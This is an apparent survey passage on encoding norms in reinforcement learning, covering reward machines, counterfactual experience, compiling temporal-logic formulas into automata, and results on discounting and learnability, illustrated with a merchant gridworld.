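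Some work on norms uses "shaping" more broadly. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues used it for any change to the reward that either guides learning or alters behaviour. Their normative restraining bolts are meant to alter behaviour by adding penalties for violations to an agent's existing reward. These penalties have to change the optimal policy whenever the agent would otherwise gain by violating a norm. Finding the right size for them is a separate problem, and Neufeld and colleagues replaced trial and error with an algorithm in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*.

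### An unchanged optimum and a changed learner

The guarantee covers the best policy, but little of what the agent does while learning it. If the merchant's table starts at 0, the first felled tree brings 50 points while an ordinary step brings 9, so for a while felling looks like the best action beside a tree. Leaving the tree alone looks better only after the entries for ordinary steps have grown past 50.

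Wiewiora showed in 2003, as Malegaonkar and colleagues recount, that potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the learner's initial values. Shaping the merchant's rewards has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and starting every value at Φ, which is −90 in "start" and 0 in "wood extracted". The learner therefore starts with low values for every state except the one that follows a breach.

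High starting values remove this difficulty. In their grid experiments, Toro Icarte's group started every entry at 2, well above the 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, so a first breakage lowers its entry instead of raising it. Reversing the potential's sign would also work, because the proof holds for any potential. With Φ(u) = v(u), felling a tree in "start" gives −130, an ordinary step −9 and reaching the rock 0. The reversed sign looks safer for prohibitions during training, though none of these papers compares the two signs on a norm.

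Malegaonkar and colleagues provide direct evidence that a penalty can harm learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. In one of their games, the agent has to discover an invisible path by trial and error, and each step off the path sends it back. They trained six types of neural network, five with memory and one without, ten times each. With a reward only for success, the networks with memory reached the goal in 14 to 20% of test runs. They then subtracted 1/128 of a point for each step off the path, which didn't change the best policy, and every network's success rate fell to zero. Adding a bonus for novel observations brought the networks with memory back to between 13 and 59%.

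Norm penalties can have the same effect as this penalty, which wasn't potential-based and didn't represent a norm. A merchant who loses points on the dangerous square outside home may learn to stay home long before discovering the reward available at the market.

### Learning one transition at a time

Toro Icarte and colleagues' third method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), learns an *option* for each pair of connected machine states. An option is a small policy for moving the machine from one state to the other, and it ends as soon as the machine changes state. While it runs, it receives the machine's ordinary reward. It also receives a bonus if the machine reaches the intended state, or a different adjustment, usually a penalty, if the machine reaches another state. A higher-level policy chooses among the options available in the current machine state and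 learns only from the machine's rewards. The agent trains all the options at once, using counterfactual experience.

This approach can learn quickly because each option has a nearby target. It can also converge to a suboptimal policy, even with tabular learning and unlimited training, because each option is trained to reach its target without regard to what comes after.

Suppose one rock is 3 steps from the merchant and 10 from the market, and another is 5 steps from the merchant and 4 from the market. Reaching the market takes 13 steps via the nearer rock and 9 via the farther one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 100 points at the market are worth about 28 at the start by the first route and 43 by the second. The option for reaching "rock visited" heads for the nearer rock because it gets its bonus sooner there. The higher-level policy can't correct this because it can choose whether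 to visit a rock but not which one.

Another problem with applying the method to norms is that, taken literally, it creates an option for the transition from "start" to "wood extracted", with a bonus for breaking the prohibition as quickly as possible. The higher-level policy should learn to avoid that option, and the designer can also delete it, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did for transitions into bad terminal states, such as the one reached by breaking a decoration. Deletion is riskier when a breach is unavoidable. If the merchant's only road runs through a dangerous square, and entering danger moves the machine to a new state, no remaining option is trained to reach the state that the merchant has to pass through.

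### The experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM and HRM with a baseline that learns over pairs of environment and machine states without using the machine's structure. They used Q-tables in two small grid games and neural networks in two continuous simulations. The simulations were a water world, where the agent steers a ball into other balls of given colours, and HalfCheetah, a running robot with six joints.

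| Setting | Runs | Result | Average running time: baseline, CRM, HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid, 4 tasks | 60 | CRM optimal; HRM faster at first, then suboptimal | 2.9 s, 32.1 s, 38.6 s |
| Minecraft-like grid, 10 tasks | 60, over 10 maps | Same order, with the baseline much further behind | 1.3 min, 49.2 min, 62.4 min |
| Water world, 10 tasks | 20, over 10 maps | CRM best; HRM faster at first | 3.1 h, 23.4 h, 37.1 h |
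| HalfCheetah, running back and forth | 20 | CRM 9 laps on average, HRM about 6 | 7.7 h, 6.4 h, 5.2 h |
| HalfCheetah, reaching a distant point | 20 | HRM best, in under 90 steps; CRM unreliable | 7.1 h, 7.4 h, 5.7 h |

The agents in the first three rows practised several tasks in turn. This favours CRM, which can use one step to update the entries for every task. When the agent had only the hardest office task to learn, CRM still beat the baseline, but by a smaller margin. CRM and HRM also take longer to run, because at every step CRM makes one update per machine state and HRM makes one per transition, although both can run many of these updates in parallel.

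The HalfCheetah tasks show when CRM helps. In the back-and-forth task, a robot that reaches one end when it should be heading for the other still generates a counterfactual experience that contains a reward. The baseline, which lacked these experiences, did no better than random after 30 million steps. In the other task, the robot must pass a series of points and is rewarded only at the end. Counterfactual experiences help little there because the robot is rarely near the last point. HRM does better on this task because it gives a bonus at each point. In the back-and-forth task, however, the robot trained with HRM ran at full speed into each turn and overshot, while the one trained with CRM learned to brake beforehand.

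Shaping had mixed results. Camacho and colleagues tested it in 2019 on versions of the office, Minecraft and water-world domains, with 30 runs in each. Adding it to QRM significantly improved performance in both grid games but not in the water world, the only one of the three that needed neural networks. The later study confirmed the gain for CRM and plain Q-learning on grids, but shaping made HRM worse there, and it made every method worse on the ten water-world tasks. Neither paper has a settled explanation for these failures. Neural networks usually start with values near 0 rather than 2, so the temporary attraction of bad endings may be part of the reason, but neither study tested this.

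These results are indirect evidence about norms. Every office task forbids breaking decorations, and two of the ten water-world tasks forbid touching a ball of the wrong colour. In both domains, a breach ends the attempt, so the agents never had to keep acting under a prohibition they had already broken.

Later researchers have extended counterfactual experience to other kinds of machine and found faster alternatives to it. *Do It for HER* combines CRM with hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed run by treating its outcome as the goal. For an automaton with |Q| states, each run yields 2|Q| artificial runs. Varricchione and colleagues found that a counterfactual learner for counting automata converged in a comparison on a small grid, so they suggested the same approach for pushdown machines. They left the algorithm to future work, and it isn't obvious how to run through every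 possible state of a stack.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) instead presents an algorithm that learns a model of the environment separately from the reward machine. The paper reports that, on office-grid tasks with the machine supplied, the algorithm needed about a hundred times fewer samples than the best published alternatives, and in one case about a thousand times fewer.

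*About Time* (2025), the extension most relevant to norms, adds clocks to reward machines so that they can express timing constraints. After each step, the algorithm generates counterfactual experience for other clock readings and delays, whereas CRM does so for other machine states. In two standard grid games, Taxi and Frozen Lake, adding this experience gave significantly higher returns and shorter episodes. Neither game involves a duty, but the method should carry over to deadlines. A merchant who reaches the market on time could learn the penalty for arriving late from that same step, provided that a clock in the machine tracks the deadline and lateness changes nothing else in the environment.

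## Compiling temporal-logic formulas into automata and rewards

A designer can write a rule as a formula and let software build the reward machine, rather than choosing every state and transition by hand. Designers usually write the formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. The software turns the formula into an automaton, which forms a product MDP together with the environment. The reward depends on which automaton states the agent reaches.

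### The operators

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace. Its grammar is

φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

where a is any atomic proposition. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are abbreviations, as they are in ordinary logic. A formula without temporal operators describes only the current step. The temporal operators look ahead from there, and the last three in the table are abbreviations too.

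| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ holds at the next step. | attack → X unload |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some step, now or later, and φ holds at every step before it. | ¬at_market U at_rock |
| φ R ψ (release), short for ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ) | ψ holds up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or forever if φ never holds. | at_rock R ¬at_market |
| ◇φ (eventually), short for true U φ | φ holds now or at some later step. | ◇at_market |
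| □φ (always), short for ¬◇¬φ | φ holds now and at every later step. | □¬at_danger |

Many papers write F for ◇ and G for □. That would be confusing here, because F(at_danger) already stands for the norm that forbids entering danger, whereas in LTL it would mean that the merchant eventually enters danger.

The example formulas for until and release both prohibit the merchant from entering the market before reaching the rock. But the until formula also requires the merchant to reach the rock, so it is false if the merchant stays at home forever, while the release formula is true. "No selling until you have a licence" normally prohibits selling without requiring anyone to get a licence, so release is the better translation, even though the English uses the word "until".

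Operators can be nested. □◇at_market means the merchant keeps coming back to the market forever, and ◇□at_home means the merchant eventually goes home for good. □(borrow → ◇return) means every loan is followed by a return, though it sets no deadline.

### What changes on finite traces

LTLf has the same grammar as LTL, but its traces are finite. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) uses LTLf to add rules to an agent that already has rewards.

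At the last step of a trace, X φ ("next φ") is false for every φ because there is no next step. LTLf therefore has a second operator, weak next, which is true at the last step and otherwise works like X. "Weak next false" is true only at the last step, so it marks the end of the trace, and De Giacomo and colleagues write it as *Last*.

Other formulas change meaning when traces are finite instead of infinite. The formulas □◇at_market and ◇□at_market have different meanings on an infinite trace, but on a finite one both just mean that the merchant is at the market at the last step. Similarly, □(borrow → ◇return) allows any finite delay on an infinite trace, but on a finite one it requires the borrower to return the axe before the trace ends.

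LTLf is slightly less expressive than finite automata. For example, it can't express "at_home holds at every second step", which a small automaton can check. LDLf extends LTLf with regular expressions and is as expressive as finite automata.

### From a formula to a reward machine

Like Bacchus and colleagues, Camacho and colleagues start from a list of pairs (r : φ), where r is a number and φ is a formula. The agent receives r at every step where the history so far satisfies φ.

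The merchant's task of visiting the rock and then the market is written ◇(at_rock ∧ ◇at_market) and has a reward of 100. Progression is a simple way to build its automaton. It uses the equivalence of ◇ψ and ψ ∨ X◇ψ, which means that either ψ holds now or ◇ψ must hold from the next step on. After each label, the procedure evaluates the parts of the formula that the label determines and keeps the rest as a new formula that the remaining trace must satisfy. Each distinct remaining formula becomes a state.

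| State (what the rest must satisfy) | Label contains | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇(at_rock ∧ ◇at_market) | at_rock | ◇at_market | 0 |
| ◇(at_rock ∧ ◇at_market) | anything else | no change | 0 |
| ◇at_market | at_market | true | 100 |
| ◇at_market | anything else | no change | 0 |
| true | any label | true | 100 |

The table leaves out the label for a square with both a rock and the market, since no such square exists. Without its last column, the table describes a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) with three states. "True" is the accepting state, since a trace that ends there satisfies the formula. Camacho and colleagues turn the DFA into a reward machine by attaching the reward to every transition into an accepting state.

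In the last row, the machine keeps giving 100 points per step because every later history also satisfies the formula. To prevent this, the designer can end the episode at the accepting state, as in the handwritten machine, or change the formula. Camacho and colleagues' formula for the coffee task has a clause that allows the agent, once it has fetched coffee, to be in the office only at the last step, so only histories that end with the first delivery satisfy the formula.

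With several pairs, the machine runs one DFA for each formula side by side, and adds up the rewards:

reward = Σₖ rₖ · 1[δₖ(qₖ, σ) is accepting]

Here qₖ is the current state of the k-th DFA, δₖ is its transition function, and σ is the label. The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Camacho and colleagues prove that this machine gives exactly the reward specified by the list of pairs on every history. The agent then learns on the product MDP as before.

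The merchant's prohibition can be a second pair. If *fell* stands for extract ∧ at_tree, the norm is □¬fell. A designer who wants to deduct 40 points for a breach can choose from at least three formulas.

| Formula, with reward −40 | When the merchant loses 40 points |
|---|---|
| ◇fell | at the first felling and at every step after it |
| ◇(fell ∧ Last) | at every felling |
| ¬fell U (fell ∧ Last) | at the first felling only |

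In an endless run with a discount factor of 0.9, felling one tree brings a total penalty of 400 points under the first formula and 40 under the other two, discounted to the moment of felling. Compiling the rule means the designer doesn't have to draw the automaton, but they still have to decide how often to penalize a breach.

Each pair has its own automaton, so a merchant who cuts down a tree receives the penalty but can still collect the 100 points at the market. Under the handwritten table, the merchant cannot collect those points after cutting down a tree.

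### How large the automaton gets

In the worst case, a formula of length n needs a DFA with on the order of 2^(2^n) states. The first exponential comes from translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, because its states are sets of subformulas. The second comes from making that automaton deterministic, because each new state is a set of old ones.

Short rules rarely come near this, because a state only has to record what is still pending, and most rules leave little pending. A rule about repaying a loan, for example, may only need to track whether the loan is outstanding. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) lists the automata for 21 small test problems. Eighteen have four states or fewer, and the largest has 25. One of the formulas, □(p → X□¬q) ∧ □(q → X□¬p), needs five states and reads like a pair of prohibitions,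 in which whoever has passed p may never afterwards pass q, and vice versa.

Automata can become large as rules are added. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, combined six rules for a nursery robot into one formula and got an automaton with 47 states. Running separate automata side by side multiplies their sizes, so ten three-state automata can produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of states. The program doesn't have to build these combinations in advance, because it can update each automaton as labels arrive, but a Q-table still needs entries for every combination the agent encounters.

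### Runs that never end

Full LTL is interpreted over infinite traces, which have no last step at which to check the automaton's state. A Büchi automaton instead accepts a trace if its run visits accepting states infinitely often.

The automaton for □(borrow → ◇return) needs only two states, an accepting state "nothing owed" and a non-accepting state "axe owed". If the borrower always returns the axe eventually, the run visits "nothing owed" infinitely often and the automaton accepts. If the borrower never returns the axe after some loan, the run stays in "axe owed" forever and the automaton rejects.

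No deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise ◇□at_home, however. It would have to detect when the merchant has come home for good, and no finite history shows whether the current stay is the last. A nondeterministic automaton can guess, but Hahn and colleagues point out that an agent can't always use such automata, because guessing correctly may require knowing the future.

A *limit-deterministic* Büchi automaton restricts the guessing. In the form Bozkurt and colleagues use, it has an initial part without accepting states and a deterministic accepting part. The only free choices are jumps from the first part to the second, which read no label. For ◇□at_home, the automaton waits in its initial state until it jumps to an accepting state, where it stays as long as the merchant is at home. If the merchant then leaves home for even one step, the automaton enters a trap state that it can never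 leave.

Every LTL formula has an automaton of this kind. In the product MDP, the jump becomes an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's, so the agent learns when to jump the same way it learns when to take any other action. Bozkurt and colleagues note that an agent that jumps too early can't undo the jump until the next episode.

Later work calls automata suited to this use "good for MDPs". *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) still builds on them for tasks that never end.

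### Turning Büchi acceptance into rewards

The obvious reward, a fixed amount for each visit to an accepting state, can favor a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. Hahn and colleagues compare a careful policy, which is certain to produce an accepting transition every ten steps, with a risky one, which has a 0.5 probability of producing one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never producing any. The careful policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.5. But if each accepting transition earns one point, the careful policy averages 0.1 points per step and the risky one 0.5.

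Their remedy is to end the run at random. They add a new state, the sink, to the product MDP and choose a number ζ between 0 and 1. Each accepting transition now leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, and the probabilities of its original destinations shrink by the factor ζ. Only the sink carries a reward, so the agent maximises the probability of reaching it. After k accepting transitions, that probability is

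1 − ζᵏ

which tends to 1 if accepting transitions never stop. With ζ = 0.99, a run that has three of them and then no more reaches the sink only about 3% of the time.

Hahn and colleagues prove that there is a threshold ζ′ < 1 such that, for every ζ above it, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. It is enough that

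(1 − ζ′) · f < d

where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its long-term pattern, and d is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ works.

In their experiments, learning was harder than the theorem suggests. In one test problem with 41 states, the agent makes a single choice between two chains. The first has accepting transitions along its length but none after it ends, while the second has none until its end, where they continue forever. In theory, any ζ is enough to identify the second chain as better. But with a low ζ, Q-learning rated both equally good after 20,000 episodes, and its estimate for the first chain reached the correct value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

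Bozkurt and colleagues raise another problem. Without discounting, Q-learning can settle on wrong values. If every entry starts at 1, for example, no update ever lowers it. They replace the sink with two discount factors, γ_B for accepting states and γ for all others. For a state x of the product MDP,

R(x) = 1 − γ_B if x is accepting, and 0 otherwise

Γ(x) = γ_B if x is accepting, and γ otherwise

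and the return of a run x₀, x₁, x₂, … is

R(x₀) + Γ(x₀)R(x₁) + Γ(x₀)Γ(x₁)R(x₂) + …

As γ approaches 1, γ_B must approach it too, but much more slowly, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. A policy's expected return then tends to its probability of satisfying the formula. They also prove that above some threshold γ′ < 1, the policy that maximizes expected return also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula.

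The two schemes are closely related, because ending the run with probability 1 − ζ and giving a reward of 1 when it ends has the same expected value as giving a reward of 1 − ζ and discounting the future by ζ. Bozkurt and colleagues in effect use the same reward and discount, but add a very slight discount everywhere else, which gives Q-learning a single solution to converge to.

Comparing the careful and risky policies shows what the second discount factor does. The figures below start from an accepting state and use the values from Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, except in the second row, where both are 0.99.

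| Reward scheme | Careful policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per accepting transition, averaged over steps | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| One discount factor | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Two discount factors | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Random jump to the sink | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With one discount factor, the careful policy loses most of its value over the nine steps between accepting states, but with two it loses almost none.

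Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method with Q-tables on grids of 20 squares, where the robot slips sideways a fifth of the time. In the nursery task, the robot has to repeatedly check on a baby and return to its charger. Several of its rules resemble duties. It must avoid a danger zone, notify an adult if the baby has woken up, and not disturb the adult if the baby is still asleep. The learned policy followed these rules in the situations that the paper depicts. But the formula combines them into one task, so the reward doesn't depend on which rule the robot breaks.

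In 2018, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening proposed the first reward scheme based on limit-deterministic automata. According to Bozkurt and colleagues, the scheme may miss a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 when the product MDP contains regions where the agent can circulate without ever reaching an accepting state.

Both thresholds depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls the existing optimality guarantees impractical because it is unclear how to choose the parameters and learning takes too many samples. The difficulty extends beyond these two schemes. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, reduce LTL to reaching a target state. They recall that, without some knowledge of the environment, no algorithm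 can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a fixed number of samples. The next section explains this result.

### Agents that follow formulas they were not trained on

All the methods so far require training a new policy for each new formula. Other researchers train one neural network to carry out any formula over a fixed set of propositions.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains an agent on fragments of automata. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random sequence of steps, each with a set of labels to reach and a set to avoid. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for hitting a label it should avoid, and either event ends the episode. The sequences get longer and harder as training goes on.

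The program receives formulas only after training. It converts each one into a limit-deterministic automaton and searches for paths from the current state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. Each path gives a sequence of labels to reach and avoid. The network estimates how well it would do on each sequence and follows the best one. The program repeats this choice whenever the automaton changes state.

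Jackermeier and Abate compared this with two earlier methods, LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL, on 16 complex formulas that a run can satisfy in finite time. They used three environments. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid of letters, while ZoneEnv and FlatWorld are continuous. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot drives among coloured regions, and in FlatWorld, several propositions can be true at once. The ranges below give the lowest and highest success rates over the formulas in each environment.

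| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, 5 formulas | 41–79% | 82–100% | 97–100% |
| ZoneEnv, 6 formulas | 14–93% | 85–89% | 90–98% |
| FlatWorld, 5 formulas | 7–100% | 0–82% | 86–100% |

DeepLTL also handles formulas about infinite runs. On one such task in LetterWorld, it completed about 18 cycles per episode, against 7 for GCRL-LTL.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) presents a method called GenZ-LTL and compares it with DeepLTL on six other, harder formulas in ZoneEnv. GenZ-LTL satisfied them in 91 to 98% of runs and DeepLTL in 0 to 24%. GenZ-LTL's developers chose these formulas, which may explain part of the gap, but the results show that DeepLTL's earlier success rates don't carry over to every formula.

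DeepLTL gives the network a list of every label that would advance the automaton. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, compress this list into a short Boolean formula. For example, the four labels {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} become a ∧ ¬c. A network that has learned to achieve a and b separately can then generalize more easily to a ∧ b. Jackermeier and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across a range of tasks.

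The formulas described in this work specify tasks about letters and coloured regions, such as alternating between blue and green while avoiding yellow, and none is a norm. The ban on yellow, □¬yellow, has the same form as the merchant's ban on dangerous squares, so these agents have at least practised simple prohibitions. The ZoneEnv comparison counts violations separately from successes, which distinguishes an agent that breaks a rule from one that only fails to finish. GenZ-LTL's violation rate reached 9% on one formula. On two others, DeepLTL never violated the formula but never satisfied it either.

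Jackermeier and Abate discount every step in DeepLTL so that the agent finishes quickly, and they accept that this may slightly lower the probability of satisfying the formula. If the formula were a prohibition, this would mean accepting a somewhat higher risk of a breach in order to finish sooner. Once the agent breaches □¬yellow by entering a yellow region, the automaton is in a trap state with no path to an accepting cycle. The search then finds no sequence for the agent to follow, although the ban on yellow still applies.

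## What discounting and limited data do to the guarantees

A designer who compiles a formula into rewards wants the policy with the highest return to be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. These policies can differ because discounting makes a late success worth less than an early one, whereas ◇at_market is equally true whether the merchant arrives tomorrow or in a year. Even if a reward scheme avoided this problem, the agent would still have to learn from a finite number of trials, and for many formulas no number fixed in advance is enough to guarantee a good policy.

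### A quick gamble against a slow certainty

Suppose the merchant earns 100 points on reaching the market and nothing otherwise, and has two routes to choose from. A mountain pass takes 3 steps, but one merchant in five falls into a ravine there and never arrives. A road takes longer but is safe. The road satisfies ◇at_market with probability 1 and the pass with probability 0.8, so the road is the right choice however long it is. A route of n steps that succeeds with probability q has the return

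100 · q · γⁿ⁻¹

| Discount factor | Pass, 3 steps | Road, 11 steps | Road, 101 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 64.8 | 34.9 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 78.4 | 90.4 | 36.6 |
| 0.999 | 79.8 | 99.0 | 90.5 |

With γ = 0.9, the merchant learns to take the risky pass. Raising γ to 0.99 corrects this if the road has 11 steps but not if it has 101. If the road is d steps longer than the pass, the merchant prefers the road only when γᵈ > 0.8, so γ has to exceed about 0.9725 for 8 extra steps and 0.9977 for 98. A designer can calculate a safe γ only with the map, because any γ below 1 fails if the road is long enough.

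### Why cleverer rewards don't help

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no reward machine with a discounted return can avoid this in general. They consider procedures that turn what the designer knows (the states, actions, labels and formula, but not the transition probabilities) into a reward specification. Such a procedure is *optimality-preserving* if, for any transition probabilities, every policy that is optimal for the rewards is also optimal for the formula. No optimality-preserving translation into discounted rewards exists for reachability formulas, which have the form ◇p.

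The proof uses two environments that the designer can't tell apart beforehand. For example, the merchant might be at a river with the market on the far side. A bridge crosses the river in one step, and there is also a landing where a ferry may come.

- In environment A, the bridge always holds and the ferry never comes.
- In environment B, the bridge collapses under one merchant in a thousand, and the ferry comes with probability 0.001 at each step.

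Waiting for the ferry never succeeds in A. In B it succeeds with probability 1, since the ferry eventually comes, while taking the bridge succeeds with probability 0.999. The right choice is therefore the bridge in A and the ferry in B.

Any reward machine that works in A must give the bridge a higher return than waiting forever, by some margin. Early steps determine almost all of a discounted return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the steps from t onwards add at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). If the ferry is made rare enough and the bridge reliable enough, the early steps of each choice barely change, so each return changes by only a fraction of the margin. The machine then still gives the bridge the higher return, even though the ferry is better in this environment.

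With the plain reward of 100 points on arrival and γ = 0.99, the bridge in environment B has a return of 99.9 and the ferry has a return of about 9. The ferry has the higher return only if the discount factor is above roughly 0.999999.

The proof doesn't require the machine to have finitely many states, so the result covers any bounded reward computed from the history. Alur and colleagues add that an easy modification extends the result to prohibitions of the form □¬p. The result is consistent with the theorems about the random sink and the two discount factors, because no single setting meets their thresholds in every environment. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) accordingly treats such schemes as proxies for the formula that are exact only in a limit their parameters can't reach.

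### Why "never" is hard to learn

Even with a perfect reward scheme, the agent has to learn how its environment behaves. The usual standard of reliability is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The user picks a tolerance and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within the tolerance of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on the tolerance, δ, the formula and the size of the environment, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

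Suppose the merchant makes deliveries forever and must never trample a neighbour's crops (□¬trample). The merchant owns two horses. One never leaves the road, and the other bolts into the field with a small probability ε on each trip. The merchant can't tell them apart by sight.

The chance of making n trips on the nervous horse without a breach is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this is 90% after 100 trips, 37% after 1,000 and 0.005% after 10,000, and it falls to 0 over an unending run. With the calm horse, it is always 1. Over an unending run, a difference of 0.001 in one transition probability therefore separates certain compliance from certain violation. Alur and colleagues call an objective *robust* if a policy that is optimal for slightly wrong probabilities is still nearly optimal for the true ones. Discounted return is robust, but they give an example in which a simple prohibition isn't.

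This makes trial trips a poor guide. After N of them, the chance that neither horse has bolted is at least (1 − ε)ᴺ. The merchant's records are then the same whichever horse is the nervous one, so the merchant can only guess. No compromise helps, because an endless series of trips must use at least one of the horses infinitely often. Any learning algorithm therefore fails, for at least one of the two possible arrangements, with probability ½(1 − ε)ᴺ or more. Keeping that below δ requires

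N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − ε)

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) derive this bound from a similar pair of environments in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 2,302 trips when ε = 0.001 and about 2.3 million when ε = 0.000001. The bound grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no N is large enough for every environment.

Their main theorem is that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that whether a trace satisfies it can always be decided within some fixed number of steps. To show that no other formula is learnable, they prove that each one has a loop of labels that gives one verdict if repeated forever, but that the trace can leave after any number of rounds and end with the opposite verdict. Making the exit from the loop a rare transition recreates the problem of the two horses. Alur and colleagues independently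 reached the same conclusion for reachability and simple prohibitions.

Yang and colleagues also tested published algorithms, including those from Hahn's and Bozkurt's groups, on a tiny environment of this kind with the formula "eventually reach h". They varied the probability of the rare transition from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. With Q-learning and Bozkurt's two discount factors, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 with more samples, but the number needed for a 90% chance increased steeply as the transition became rarer. The other algorithms behaved similarly. A user who doesn't know the transition's probability can't tell how likely a given agent is to have learned a near-optimal policy.

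### Rules with a fixed horizon

The positive half of the theorem follows mostly from existing results. If the first H steps always determine whether the formula holds, the agent can run for H steps in the product MDP and receive a reward of 1 if the trace satisfies the formula. Learning algorithms for fixed-length runs already have sample bounds.

A fixed horizon helps because very rare events no longer matter much. Suppose the merchant must avoid trampling crops for only the next 1,000 trips, and accepts a 5% risk of a breach over those trips. A horse that bolts once in a million trips is then acceptable, although it would certainly break the unlimited rule eventually. A horse too nervous to meet the target would probably bolt during a long enough trial, and about 58,400 consecutive trips without an incident are enough to rule one out with 95% confidence. That is a large number of trips,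 but it doesn't depend on the unknown ε.

The fixed horizon has to cover the whole rule, however, and not only each occasion on which it applies. "Return the axe within ten steps of borrowing it" looks finitary, and ten steps do settle any single loan. As a standing rule it is

□(borrow → return within ten steps)

and no fixed number of steps shows that every future loan will be on time. Like the ban on trampling, it falls outside the theorem's positive half. The same goes for a duty to unload at the moment of any attack. "For the next 1,000 steps" brings such rules back inside, at some cost in notation. Yang and colleagues point out that "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms in LTL, and its automaton has to count the steps.

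Switching to LTLf doesn't by itself remove the difficulty. Finite traces can still be arbitrarily long, and Palasamudram and colleagues note that an LTLf goal amounts to reaching a target state, which is one of the hard cases. The rule becomes finitary only if there is a cap on the length of every episode. Many experiments can easily use such a cap, but the guarantee then covers only conduct up to the cap.

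### Averages instead of discounts

Some rewards do match the formula exactly. A *limit-average* return is the long-run average reward per step,

lim inf as t → ∞ of E[(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / t]

where E is the expected value. Delay doesn't affect it, since any finite stretch of steps vanishes in the average. Alur and colleagues give a two-state machine for reachability that issues 0 points per step until p is true and 1 point per step forever after. Its limit-average return is exactly the probability of reaching p. In environment B, the bridge scores 0.999 and the ferry 1.

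For a prohibition, the agent instead earns 1 point per step until the first breach and 0 afterwards. The return is then the probability of never breaching. After one breach, the agent earns nothing whatever it does, so it has no incentive to comply again.

The approach has difficulty with formulas such as □◇at_market. Alur and colleagues prove that no machine that reads only labels can translate this formula, because frequent visits to the market earn a higher average reward than rare ones, even though both satisfy the formula if they continue forever. They left open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states and actions could translate it. Le and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, show that such a machine can translate every LTL formula.

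Their construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Software searches the product MDP for regions where the agent can stay forever by taking one prescribed action in each state, and where staying satisfies the formula. The machine gives 1 point for each step inside such a region, but if the agent departs from the prescribed action there, the machine gives 0 from then on. An agent that settles in such a region averages 1 point per step in the long run, however long it took to get there and however rarely it visits the market afterwards.

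If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine keeps a list of those observed so far and recalculates the regions whenever a new one appears. This makes the machine exponentially large, because 100 conceivable transitions give 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists. The machine also depends on its environment, so the designer can't reuse it on another map.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

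Le and colleagues turn their translation into a learning method by solving a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the tolerance is 1/k, and the permitted failure probability is 1/k². These probabilities add up to about 1.64, so the expected number of failed rounds is finite. Above some unknown discount factor, a good enough solution to the discounted problem is also optimal for the average reward. So with probability 1, every policy from some round onwards is optimal. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and an agent that observes the state fully. The transition probabilities need not be known, but the proof gives no bound on the number of rounds. In environment B, with the two-state reachability machine, the merchant would keep choosing the bridge for roughly the first million rounds.

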